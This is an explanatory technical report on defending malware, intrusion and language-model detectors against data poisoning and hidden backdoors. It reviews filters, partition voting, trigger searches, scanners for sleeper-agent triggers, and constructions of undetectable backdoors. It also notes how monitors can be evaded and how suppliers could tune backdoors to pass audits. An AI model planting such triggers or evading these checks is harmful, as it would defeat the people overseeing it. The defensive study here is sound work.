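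To protect the feed, Dolejš and colleagues trained three more models on a separate set of files. One used the distribution of bytes, one used content such as text strings, and one used the file's structure. A file entered the training set only if all three classified it the same way. This stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered files and kept 84.5% of the clean data. The structural model alone caught 94.2% of those altered files.

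The study gives no such figure for the lightest alterations, which did the most harm. The 95.6% therefore applies to poison that would do a detector little harm even if it stayed in the training data.

Losing 15.5% of the clean data is also a serious drawback. Suppose a feed of 100,000 files contains 1,000 poisoned ones of the heavily altered kind. The filter would stop 956 of those and 15,345 clean files, so only about one rejected file in 17 would be poisoned. The 44 poisoned files that got through would still outnumber the five variants that made most of the Android detectors flag TikTok. The rejected clean files are those on which three models disagree, so they probably include many of the new and unusual files that the detector most needs to learn from. The team would need to have an analyst check the rejected files, or run them on an isolated test machine, before throwing them away.

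### Voting among models trained on separate data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits how much any one record can affect the result, with a mathematical guarantee, rather than trying to find the poisoned records. It uses a hash of each record's content to assign the record to one of k parts, trains a separate model on each part, and has the k models vote on every new input.

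Adding or removing one record changes one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning verdict leads by m votes, turning one of its votes into a vote for the runner-up cuts the lead by two. The verdict therefore stays the same as long as the number of added or removed records is no more than:

⌊m / 2⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and m is one smaller if a tie would go to the runner-up. An altered or relabelled record counts as two changes because it amounts to removing one record and adding another. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger wouldn't fool models trained only on clean data. The guarantee is only that the verdict matches the one clean data would have produced, which may still be wrong.

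With five models, the method tolerates at most two poisoned records, and only when the vote is unanimous. A vote of 4 to 1 tolerates one. Yang and colleagues tested the method with five models against 100 near-copies per target, far more than the guarantee covers. Splitting 100 copies at random among five parts of the training data puts about 20 in each, so every model trains on poisoned records and there is no majority of clean models.

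Tolerating more poison takes many more models. If a share s of the models votes for the winner in a two-way vote, the lead is (2s − 1)k, so to tolerate r poisoned records a team needs:

k ≥ 2r / (2s − 1)

A guarantee against 100 poisoned records with 90% agreement requires 250 models. With the roughly 160,000 training files in the Bi-Iocane experiments, each model would learn from about 640 files. The guarantee also has to cover the poisoned files for all 60 targets, 6,000 in total, which would require 15,000 models with about 11 files each.

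Levine and Feizi's results on images show how much training on such small sets reduces accuracy. The last column gives the number of training images an attacker can add or remove while the method is still guaranteed to classify at least half of the test images correctly.

| Images | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
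| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Road signs | 50 | 784 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Road signs | 100 | 392 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Small photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |

Using more models gave more protection on digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples, with a small loss of accuracy. On photographs and road signs, using more than 50 models reduced both protection and accuracy, because the individual models became so poor that their votes were widely split.

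Malware and network attacks are probably closer to the photographs. Rare attacks are harder still, because each model gets so few examples of them. The corrected CIC-IDS2017 data has 738 botnet flows, so each of 250 models would train on about three. Severi and colleagues rule out such certified defences for security use as degrading a model too much for a field with strict limits on false positives.

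Those limits also weaken the guarantee. To keep false alarms low, a team might raise an alert only if at least t of the k models vote "malicious". Each poisoned record can remove at most one vote, so a malicious file with v such votes still triggers an alert with up to v − t poisoned records. With 250 models and 230 votes for "malicious", a simple majority rule tolerates about 105 poisoned records. If the team requires 200 votes, the rule tolerates only 30 for the same file.

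Later work has improved the method modestly. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting between the top two classes. This raised the share of images classified correctly with a guarantee by up to 3 to 4 points over earlier partition methods, and by more on a boosted version. A detector that chooses only between "malicious" and "harmless" would gain nothing, because the second round would repeat the first. Other voting schemes may not do much better. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its models learn as much as possible from few examples.

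The method is more practical if an attacker can change labels but not records. Each model can then learn general features from all the records, ignoring their labels, and use only the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 models, this version kept 89.0% accuracy on the photographs and tolerated 392 changed labels. It wouldn't help against AndroVenom or Bi-Iocane, which add new files, but it could suit a store of past alerts if the team trusts the contents of the alerts more than the analysts' verdicts on them.

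A team could also divide the data by supplier instead of by content. The same counting argument would then give the number of corrupted suppliers the vote could tolerate, because each supplier could change only one vote, however many files it sent. This would require reliable records of which supplier sent each file, and an attacker who can open accounts freely could still pose as many different suppliers. The method would best suit a team with a dozen or more contracted feeds. It would be least useful to a team that gets nearly all its data from a single public service.

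## Can a finished model be checked for a hidden backdoor?

A team that buys a detector or downloads a language model usually gets the finished model without its training data, so the team can't screen that data. The checks it can run depend on its access to the model.

| What the team has | What it can do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Test the model on its own items, with and without guessed triggers | Any trigger that nobody guesses |
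| The weights (the model's parameters) | Use the model's internal calculations to search for triggers, and try to extract memorised training text | Triggers of a kind that the search doesn't cover |
| The weights and a small trusted dataset | Compare the model with a reference model trained on the trusted data, and try to repair it | Faults that also occur in the trusted data |

Testers can rarely find a backdoor by guessing its trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a language model that names the right capital city even when the user suggests a wrong one. If the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user instead. A tester would have to think of that phrase, since the model's other answers give no hint of it.

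Trying every possible trigger is feasible only when the trigger is very short. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tried about 24,000 tokens (words or word pieces) on about 150 prompts each, or 3.6 million queries for a one-token trigger in a known position. Trying every two-token trigger from the same list would take about 86 billion queries.

### Searching for the smallest change

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers, searches for a backdoor's trigger so that testers don't have to guess it. For each class, it looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign many different images to that class. Suppose a model sorts images into ten classes, and the search has to alter about 100 pixels to reach each of the first nine but only nine pixels to reach the tenth. The tenth class is suspect because a backdoor creates this kind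 of shortcut, and the nine pixels probably resemble the trigger.

The idea is hard to apply to network flows. A flow record may contain a duration in microseconds, a packet count and a port number, and there is no natural way to combine changes in these into a single measure of size. Rescaling the features gives them similar ranges, but their distributions and meanings still differ. If a detector only separates attacks from harmless traffic, the team can search for the smallest change that makes it label attacks as harmless, but there are no other classes to compare that change with.

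### Ten poisoned flows in a million

*Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026), a study from the defence company Thales, confirms that Neural Cleanse needs substantial changes before it works on flows. The study changes one feature at a time and uses a second model for comparison. The researchers trained a neural network on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (the successor to CIC-IDS2017), which describes each flow by more than 80 features. They then planted backdoors that made the network classify attacks as harmless.

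The study's main claim is that poisoning 0.001% of the training data, or ten flows in every million, is enough to plant a backdoor. It doesn't give the number of flows the network trained on, so the exact number of poisoned flows is unknown. The table gives the results for password-guessing attacks, and its last column shows the effect of a repair described below.

| Poisoning ratio | Poisoned flows per million | Attack success rate | After repair |
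|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 50 | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 100 | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 500 | 100% | 1% |

A success rate of 28% is well below the high rates claimed in the abstract, and this backdoor became reliable only at 50 poisoned flows per million. Other triggers needed fewer poisoned flows. Averaged over four kinds of attack, triggers in timing features, such as the total time between reply packets, came close to the maximum success rate at very low poisoning ratios, as did a trigger that combined two packet rates. Accuracy on unaltered traffic stayed at about 97% when the researchers poisoned two features together.

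An attacker may not be able to produce these records with real traffic. A flow's packets per second equal its packet count divided by its duration. If the researchers changed one of these numbers and left the others alone, as their description suggests, no real flow could have produced the record, and a simple consistency check would expose it.

### One feature at a time

To look for a trigger, Spelter and colleagues take flows that the model classifies as attacks and change a single feature i. They try adding an amount δ, replacing the value with δ, and replacing it with values taken from harmless flows. For each feature, the search looks for the smallest δ that satisfies:

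share of these flows that the model now calls harmless ≥ τ

The threshold τ might be 80%. The search never combines features, so it doesn't have to weigh a change in duration against a change in packet count.

The search failed when the researchers used it alone. In one test they had poisoned the number of reply packets per second, but the search ranked that feature 21st because 20 others needed a smaller change. Even a clean detector relies heavily on some features, and changing one of those can also disguise an attack.

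The researchers therefore trained a reference model by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. It has the same design as the suspect model but learns only from a small set of trusted data. They run the search on both models and calculate two drift scores for each feature:

D = |smallest δ in the suspect model − smallest δ in the reference model|

A = |highest success rate in the suspect model − highest success rate in the reference model|

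They divide each drift by the largest one found for any feature, which gives d and a, both between 0 and 1. The final score is:

(d + a + √(d² + a²)) / 3

| Poisoned feature | Highest score | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow duration | Flow duration, 1.070 | Shortest active period, 0.667 | Variation in time between packets, 0.527 |
| Total time between reply packets | Reply packets per second, 0.914 | Total time between reply packets, 0.889 | Longest time between reply packets, 0.667 |
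| Reply packets per second | Reply packets per second, 0.986 | Not reported | Not reported |

When Spelter and colleagues poisoned the total time between reply packets, that feature scored second, behind one they had left alone. This contradicts their claim that the poisoned feature consistently scored significantly higher than the others and stood out unambiguously. The wrong ranking is understandable because both features depend on how quickly replies arrive. An analyst who checked the top two features would have found the poisoned one in all three cases, but a program that acted only on the top feature would have picked the wrong feature in one of them.

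A bigger problem with the formula is that even a clean model would have a feature with a score of at least 0.667. The researchers divide by the largest drift, so some feature always has a = 1, however small the drifts are, and its score is at least (0 + 1 + 1) / 3. If the same feature had the largest drift on both measures, it would get the maximum of 1.138. The study reports no scores for a clean model, so there is no evidence that a score of 0.914 or 1.070 indicates a backdoor. A team that already suspects a backdoor can use the ranking to decide where to look first. To use it as a test, the team could train several clean models on trusted data and measure how large the undivided drifts between them usually are.

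The study also gives no rankings for triggers that combine two features. If a backdoor needs both values at once, changing either one alone may have no effect.

### Repairing the detector

Spelter and colleagues tested fine-pruning, which doesn't need the original data. It compares each neuron's activity with and without the trigger, then switches off the neurons most involved in the backdoor, one after another, until the attack rarely works. A short round of training on clean data then restores the detector's ordinary performance. They report no results for using the trigger to find and remove the poisoned records before retraining.

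Fine-pruning cut the attack success rate to 3% or less in four of the five cases in the table above. The exception was the poisoning ratio of 0.005%, where 26% of the attacks still succeeded. An attacker who wanted to plant as few records as possible might well choose that ratio, because it is the lowest at which the backdoor worked every time. The study doesn't explain the result, which may be due to chance in one training run. Fine-pruning also depends on the search, because a team must find the trigger before it can compare neurons with and without it.

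Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, look for the trigger by asking which features each verdict depended on. Their method covers networks built from units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. For any single input, each unit is either on or off, so the whole network reduces to a weighted sum of the features. If β is the weight of a feature in that sum and x its value, the feature's contribution to the verdict is:

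βx

The researchers calculate these contributions for every flow that the model classifies as harmless and group flows with similar contributions. This resembles activation clustering, but it also shows which feature distinguishes a group from the others. An analyst then has to decide whether the difference is suspicious.

The researchers tested the method on about 1.9 million flows from simulated attacks on a small company. The trigger used a packet's time-to-live, the counter that limits how far it can travel. The largest value in a flow was normally between 62 and 64. The researchers set it to 66 in 1% of the data and labelled the attacks among those flows harmless. The method produced two groups. All 3,233 flows in the smaller group had a value of 66, compared with only three in the larger group.

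To remove the backdoor, the researchers traced the active paths, the chains of connections that run from a feature to the output through units that are on. They deleted the first connection of each path that the suspicious group commonly used, and did not need to retrain the detector.

| Trigger | Attacks caught without the trigger, before and after repair | Attacks caught with the trigger, before and after repair |
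|---|---|---|
| One time-to-live feature | 91.3%, 90.9% | 5.2%, 90.9% |
| Two time-to-live features | 90.9%, 90.9% | 0.0%, 90.5% |

The repair worked very well, but this trigger was easy to find. It was a value that never occurred in clean traffic but appeared in 1% of the records, so counting the values in that field would have revealed it. At the 0.001% ratio in the Thales study, the same dataset would contain about 19 poisoned flows. The repair considers only paths that a group of flows has used more than 50 times, so it would need a lower limit to handle so few.

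The method also needs data that contains the trigger, so it suits a team that has its training data and wants to know what the model learned from it, but not a team that has only a downloaded model.

Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a backdoor from overfitting. A detector trained on UNSW-NB15, where time-to-live helps predict the label, could show the same pattern as a poisoned one even though nobody had tampered with the data. The team would want to correct the overfitting too, because an attacker can set the time-to-live just as easily in either case.

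### Scanning language models

Trigger search is harder with language models because they have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens, triggers can be several tokens long, and the team may not know what the backdoor makes the model do.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, shorten the search by getting the model to reveal parts of its training data. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat and lets it continue the text. It does this with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce whole poisoned examples, trigger included. The scanner collects strings that recur in this output and puts each in front of ordinary prompts, looking for three signs of a trigger:

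- The model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- The output becomes more predictable.
- The output differs greatly from what the model writes without the string.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026)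 adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that a company offers only as an online service.

These tests didn't include alert triage, where a backdoor might only change a verdict to "benign". A triage model's output is already predictable, so the second sign would be weaker. The backdoor might also have no effect on general prompts, in which case the team would have to run the scan with real alerts.

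A method called BAIT looks for the malicious output instead of the trigger. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), it assumes that a backdoored model given the first token of the attacker's text will complete the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore only has to search over possible first tokens. It probably wouldn't help with a triage model, because a clean one also normally answers "benign".

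The test closest to triage is in *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. One group of models classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and the token "pls" makes them call a harmful message safe. The strongest of these backdoors worked 70% to 100% of the time on five of the six base models, but only 15% on the sixth.

Hughes and colleagues assumed that the defender has the weights and knows what behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean reference model. They ranked a list of 24,000 tokens by how often each produced the bad behaviour. Across all kinds of backdoor, the true trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. The test was favourable because they had added the trigger to the list and tried every token in the position the trigger had in training. Three methods that build a trigger step by step from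 the model's internal calculations never found the true one, though they found other strings that made the model misbehave.

In many models, these other strings were so common that the ranking was of little use. In one safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the verdict on harmful messages to "safe". The search couldn't isolate a backdoor there, but it showed that the model was unfit for use.

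Pruning was also less reliable than in the Thales study. Hughes and colleagues removed parts of the models without knowing the trigger. Removing half of certain components cut the success rate of one kind of backdoor from about 21% to 10% or less, but the models lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. With another kind, which made answers negative in tone, removing 90% raised the success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the general knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.

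Triggers that consist of a meaning instead of a fixed phrase are harder still to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers, for example a statement that the year is 2028, from the behaviour they set off. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A partial result can still be useful. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked strings such as "you are now deployed" first for a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. None of these strings set off the backdoor, but a tester could use them to choose which words to try next.

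*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) provides weak evidence because it tested a detector on only 40 responses from a single model. Half of the prompts already contained the trigger. A detector like this might notice a backdoor once it is triggered, but it can't find one before then.

### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that better search methods can't find every backdoor. In their setting, a dishonest company trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key that lets it change any classification by slightly altering the input.

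The first construction works with any classifier, and a client who can only send queries can't detect it. It uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a signature check to the model and hides signatures in unimportant details of the input, such as the last digits of a number. A valid signature makes the model give the company's chosen verdict. To find an input on which this model differs from the original, the client would have to forge a signature. A client who inspected the weights might notice the added check, but still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor.

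The second construction survives full inspection of the weights and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, which computes:

verdict = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The training procedure draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and adjusts only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest company instead picks a secret list of numbers k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half. The gᵢ still look random to anyone who doesn't know k. Adding k to an input shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. This reverses the sign of the whole sum and changes the verdict.

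Both proofs depend on cryptographic assumptions. The first assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Some newer encryption methods rely on the same assumption. The proofs rule out only searches that finish in a reasonable time, since unlimited computing power could break the cryptography. They also don't show that every backdoor is hidden in this way.

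Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the cosine construction an outsider can efficiently find changes that work even better than the secret key. Their own construction, which covers deep networks, gives the key holder a real advantage. With the key, the company can find pairs of very different inputs that receive almost the same output. Even unlimited computing power would barely help a client tell the backdoored model from an honest one. However, the construction requires a first layer of random numbers that training never changes, and later layers that don't magnify or shrink differences too much. Many ordinary detectors don't meet these conditions.

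In all of these constructions, the attacker interferes with the model or its random numbers. Someone who can only add records to a malware feed has much less control. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor planted only through the labels of poisoned data can't have this kind of protection. The attacker can only plant a rule that training can learn from labelled examples, and a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn it too.

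Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a simple secret rule and 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. With a rule of the kind used in cryptography, neither the backdoored models nor the defender's models did better than guessing.

The proof assumes that the defender already has inputs labelled as triggered or not, which a team with a newly downloaded model lacks. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing trigger search to propose inputs and the suspect model's own answers to label them. This worked well for triggers made of up to eight required strings, but mostly failed for ten. The search also required knowing the malicious output in advance. The proof removes the cryptographic obstacle for poisoned labels, but the team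 still has to find its first examples. The proof also doesn't cover clean-label backdoors whose training inputs the attacker has specially designed.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that remove a backdoor whether or not anyone can detect it, and compares them to washing your hands without first checking for germs. The methods avoid relying on the model's answer to the suspicious input itself.

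For example, a program might add numbers but give wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, say 7, asks the program for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, and then asks it to add the results, 27 and 23. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so if the user repeats this with many random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly 50. The method would also work if an attacker had corrupted only the answer to 20 + 30.

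This works because addition has a known structure that connects the answer for one input to the answers for others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for tasks where the correct answers nearly follow a linear formula, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules, including shallow decision trees. Their methods require only queries to the model. Nobody has shown that the difference between malware and harmless software has such a structure, so these methods are not yet a practical way to repair a malware detector.

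A simpler defence is to average the model's verdicts on many copies of an input, each with random noise added. This can defeat a backdoor if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input. But an attacker who expects this defence can use a larger trigger or corrupt the verdicts for everything near the chosen input. Further training may also fail to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same answers but standard training no longer changes it.

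### When an audit finds nothing

How much a clean result should reassure a team depends on how likely the audit was to find the kind of backdoor in question. Let p be the team's estimate, before the audit, that the model has a backdoor, and d the chance that the audit would find it. If the audit never raises false alarms, the probability that a model with a clean result still has a backdoor is:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

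Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a backdoor, and an audit then finds none. Microsoft's scanner found 88% of the fixed-response backdoors in its tests, and at that detection rate the probability falls to about 1.3%. If the audit had only a 10% chance of finding the backdoor, the probability falls to 9.1%. For a backdoor that no efficient search can find, it stays at 10%.

Both numbers depend on where the model came from. A dishonest supplier can run the published scanners before releasing a model and keep changing the backdoor until none of them detects it. The supplier can also insert the backdoor by editing the weights directly, a case Kaneko's proof doesn't cover. A team that trained the model itself and distrusts only one of its feeds also has the training data, so it can compare versions trained with and without that feed. For a small malware or traffic detector from an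 unknown source, training a replacement on trusted data may take less work than a thorough audit. Few teams could train a replacement for a large language model.

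## How does a team test a model before trusting it with alerts?

Data screening, tests on trusted held-out data and searches for triggers each miss some kinds of poisoning, so a team needs to combine several tests and decide in advance which results would stop a release. The full procedure suits a team that trains its own detector.

The running example is a fictional company that trains a malware detector on a million files from four sources. All figures about the company are made up.

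| Source | Training files | Who can add files or influence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Public sample-sharing service | 700,000 | Anyone who can upload a file; antivirus engines supply the labels |
| Commercial feed | 200,000 | The supplier, and whoever sends files to the supplier |
| Files from the company's own machines | 80,000 | Employees and anyone who can email them; analysts supply the labels |
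| Past incident investigations | 20,000 | Four investigators |

### List who can write to the data

The team starts with this table to decide which attacks are worth simulating. For each source, the team also estimates how many records one person could add between retrainings without anyone noticing. It should trace each feed to its origin, because a commercial feed that resells files from the public service isn't an independent source.

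The FRAME questionnaire from Shapira and colleagues can help rank the threats. They designed it for people who know their own system but not the research on attacking models, and tried it on six real applications, including an email security system. A language model rewords the general questions to fit the owner's description of the system. The people who run the data pipeline still have to answer the questions, since only they are likely to remember, for example, an old account that can still edit labels.

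### Fix the operating point on trusted files

The company has a trusted hold-out of 200,000 harmless files and 20,000 malicious ones. It allows a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it scores half of the harmless files and sets the threshold where 100 of those 100,000 score above it. It then counts false alarms on the other half, which could easily number anywhere from 70 to 130 by chance. With only 10,000 harmless files in each half, the team would expect ten false alarms but might see anywhere from two to 20, a range too wide to be much use.

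The team uses the same rule to set a separate threshold for each new version of the detector. Otherwise, a shift in the threshold, like the one in the poisoned feed that Dolejš and colleagues simulated, could look like a loss of what the detector had learned, or hide a real loss.

In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft of voluntary NIST guidance, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) recommend tracking thresholds along with each model's other settings. They also warn that an F1 score can obscure results when false alarms matter more to an organisation than missed attacks.

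### Leave out one source at a time

Next, the team retrains the detector four times, each time without one source, and compares the verdicts on the 20,000 malicious hold-out files.

| Source left out | Malicious files caught | Caught only without this source | Caught only with this source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19,000 | – | – |
| Public service | 17,900 | 40 | 1,140 |
| Commercial feed | 18,800 | 62 | 262 |
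| Own machines | 18,940 | 35 | 95 |
| Investigations | 18,900 | 30 | 130 |

Recall falls when the team leaves out any one of the four sources, so all four seem worth keeping. The third column is more useful for finding poison because it shows how many malicious files the detector misses when it trains with a source but catches when it trains without it.

Some of these differences are due to chance. To find out how many, the team also retrains five times on all the data, changing only the random choices made in training. Between these runs, 25 to 45 files from many malware families change verdict in each direction. The commercial feed's 62 is above that range, and 41 of the 62 files belong to one family. Analysts search the feed for files resembling that family and find 90 near-copies of one member, all labelled harmless. They can't tell whether an attacker planted the copies or the supplier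 made a mistake, but they can remove them either way. The retrained detector catches 19,041 files.

The team should make the same comparison for harmless files, looking for any that the detector flags only when a particular source is present. This would reveal the mislabelled variants of TikTok.

This test fails if two sources contain the same poison, because leaving out either one changes nothing. The team should therefore leave out related sources together as well. A very large source is also a problem, since a detector trained on the other 300,000 files differs in many ways that have nothing to do with poison. The team can divide such a source by month or by submitter instead. No comparison will reveal a hidden file if the hold-out contains nothing like it.

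### Plant marked poison in an isolated copy

In the first three steps, the team looks for poison already in the data. In the fourth, it measures how much damage new poison could do. The team copies the training data to a machine with no connection to the live pipeline, adds poison at increasing ratios, and retrains the model.

The team doesn't need working malware for this, because it can make the test records from feature data it already has. It gives every planted record an identifier so that the live pipeline will reject the record if it ends up there by mistake. The team deletes the poisoned models after the test.

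The company runs two versions of the test. In one, it gives randomly chosen records the wrong label. In the other, it adds an artificial marker to harmless records, keeps their correct labels, and later puts the same marker on 1,000 malicious test records. It repeats each run three times and averages the results.

Even a clean detector misses some of the marked test records, so the team has to allow for that. If m₀ is the share that the clean detector misses and m the share that the poisoned one misses, the excess is:

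E = (m − m₀) / (1 − m₀)

| Poisoning ratio | Planted files | Recall with random wrong labels | Marked malicious records missed, of 1,000 | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95.2% | 50 | 0% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95.2% | 62 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95.0% | 430 | 40% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 93.9% | 905 | 90% |

With random wrong labels, the drop in recall at 0.1% is no larger than the differences between repeated runs. Because the team chose those records at random, this column gives only a lower bound on the danger. The marker column probably overstates the danger, because the team can choose any marker, while an attacker can change only some features of a file without breaking it.

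The marker becomes dangerous somewhere between 100 and 1,000 files, so the team should test more ratios in that range. It can then compare the result with its list of who can write to the data. If one account on the public service could add 1,000 files between retrainings, the team might accept no more than 100 from any one account. An attacker could get around that limit by using ten accounts, so the team also needs to limit how many similar files it accepts.

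Planted poison is also a good test of the team's data screening, because the team already knows which records are bad. Suppose the screening removes 20,000 good files and 700 of the 1,000 marked ones. The team should retrain on what is left and measure the excess again, since the remaining 300 marked files might be enough for the attack to work.

### Test the monitors too

A team may pair its detector with a second model, such as a drift detector, which picks out files unlike those in the training data so that analysts can examine the ones the main detector is most likely to get wrong. Yang, Lie and Papernot tested what happens when an attacker has to fool both models in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (August 2026). Li, Akil and Bertino observe in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) that researchers have studied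 drift and evasion separately.

The Toronto researchers used one collection of Windows programs and one of Android apps. The attacker knew a tenth of the training data and could add altered harmless files with correct labels. An attack succeeded only if the main detector classified a malicious file as harmless and the drift detector did not send that file to analysts. In most tests the analysts examined 500 files, about 8% of the month's Windows programs or 12% of its Android apps. Few companies could examine that large a share of their files by hand.

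The attack's results against the main detector alone are evidence of evasion, not damage from poisoning. With 100 poisoned Windows files, the attack succeeded 87% to 100% of the time, depending on which model the attacker had used to design the trigger. The same alterations had fooled an unpoisoned detector 96% to 100% of the time, so the success rate was the same or lower with poisoning.

Poisoning made a clearer difference when the attacker could change only 50 features of an Android app. In one version of that test, the attack succeeded 72% of the time without poison and 88% of the time with 4,000 poisoned apps.

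The two drift detectors measure unfamiliarity differently. CADE uses a neural network that places similar files close together and finds the centre of each class. If d is a file's distance from a centre, m the median distance for training files of that class, and b a constant, its score for the class is:

|d − m| / (b × m)

CADE sends a file to analysts if its score is high for every class. Transcendent instead asks how typical a file is of the class that the detector assigned to it. Let p be the share of that class's training files that are at least as untypical as the new file, and q the highest such share for any other class. The score is:

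p × (1 − q)

Analysts check the files with the lowest scores. A file with p = 0.1 and q = 0.5 scores 0.05, so it is much more likely to be checked than one with p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, which scores 0.54.

Larger alterations could make the attack less successful against CADE, because they moved a file away from the centre of the harmless class and made it look unfamiliar. Transcendent instead measures how far a file lies from the boundary between the classes, so it could treat a strange file deep on the harmless side as a typical harmless one. A team that tested only one kind of monitor could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

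More poison could also make the combined attack less successful. Yang and colleagues explain that the drift detector's network has to tell the poisoned files apart, and moves them outwards when it runs out of room near the centre of the harmless files. In one test on Windows files, raising the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 doubled the average distance of the attacker's malware from that centre, from 1.15 to 2.33. With a larger network and the same kind of trigger, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. A team can't rely on this effect for protection, but a test at 1% alone could miss an attack that works better at 0.1%.

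When Transcendent used the main detector's own last layer instead of a separate network, the attacker evaded both models much more often. A monitor that depends on the same internal numbers as the detector is likely to fail along with it, so the team should count how many of its marked malicious records get past both the detector and the monitor.

The drift detector also chose which files entered the next training set, which gives an attacker a reason to make poisoned files look unusual. As a worst case, the researchers assumed that every file added this way was poisoned.

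### A watch list, and the rule of three

The company keeps a watch list of 300 files whose verdicts must never change. Two hundred are malicious and come from its own past incidents or from malware common in its industry. The other hundred are harmless programs it must not block, such as its payroll software and printer drivers. The files are not in the training data, and only the testing group knows which ones they are.

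The team records each verdict and how far the score is from the threshold. If a malicious file's score falls from 0.97 to 0.84 and the threshold is 0.80, the verdict is still right, but an analyst should find out why the score dropped.

All 300 verdicts stay the same in the example. They had also stayed the same before the team removed the bad files from the commercial feed, because the family those files protected wasn't on the watch list. A perfect result applies only to what is on the list.

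Statisticians have a shortcut for perfect results, called the rule of three. Suppose that a detector fails on a share p of all cases and that a team tests n of them, chosen independently and at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

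If a detector handles 300 cases without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than 1%. This means that a detector with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. A single failure in the 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the team would need 3,000 cases without a failure.

The rule doesn't apply to the watch list, because the team picked those files by hand. It also holds only if failures are independent. If 300 random files come from only 30 families, and each family tends to be caught or missed as a whole, the test is closer to a test on 30 cases, and the limit is about 10%. The rule is also less reliable when the team makes repeated attempts. A detector with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing a test on 300 random cases. If the team tries ten such detectors, each on a fresh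 sample, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

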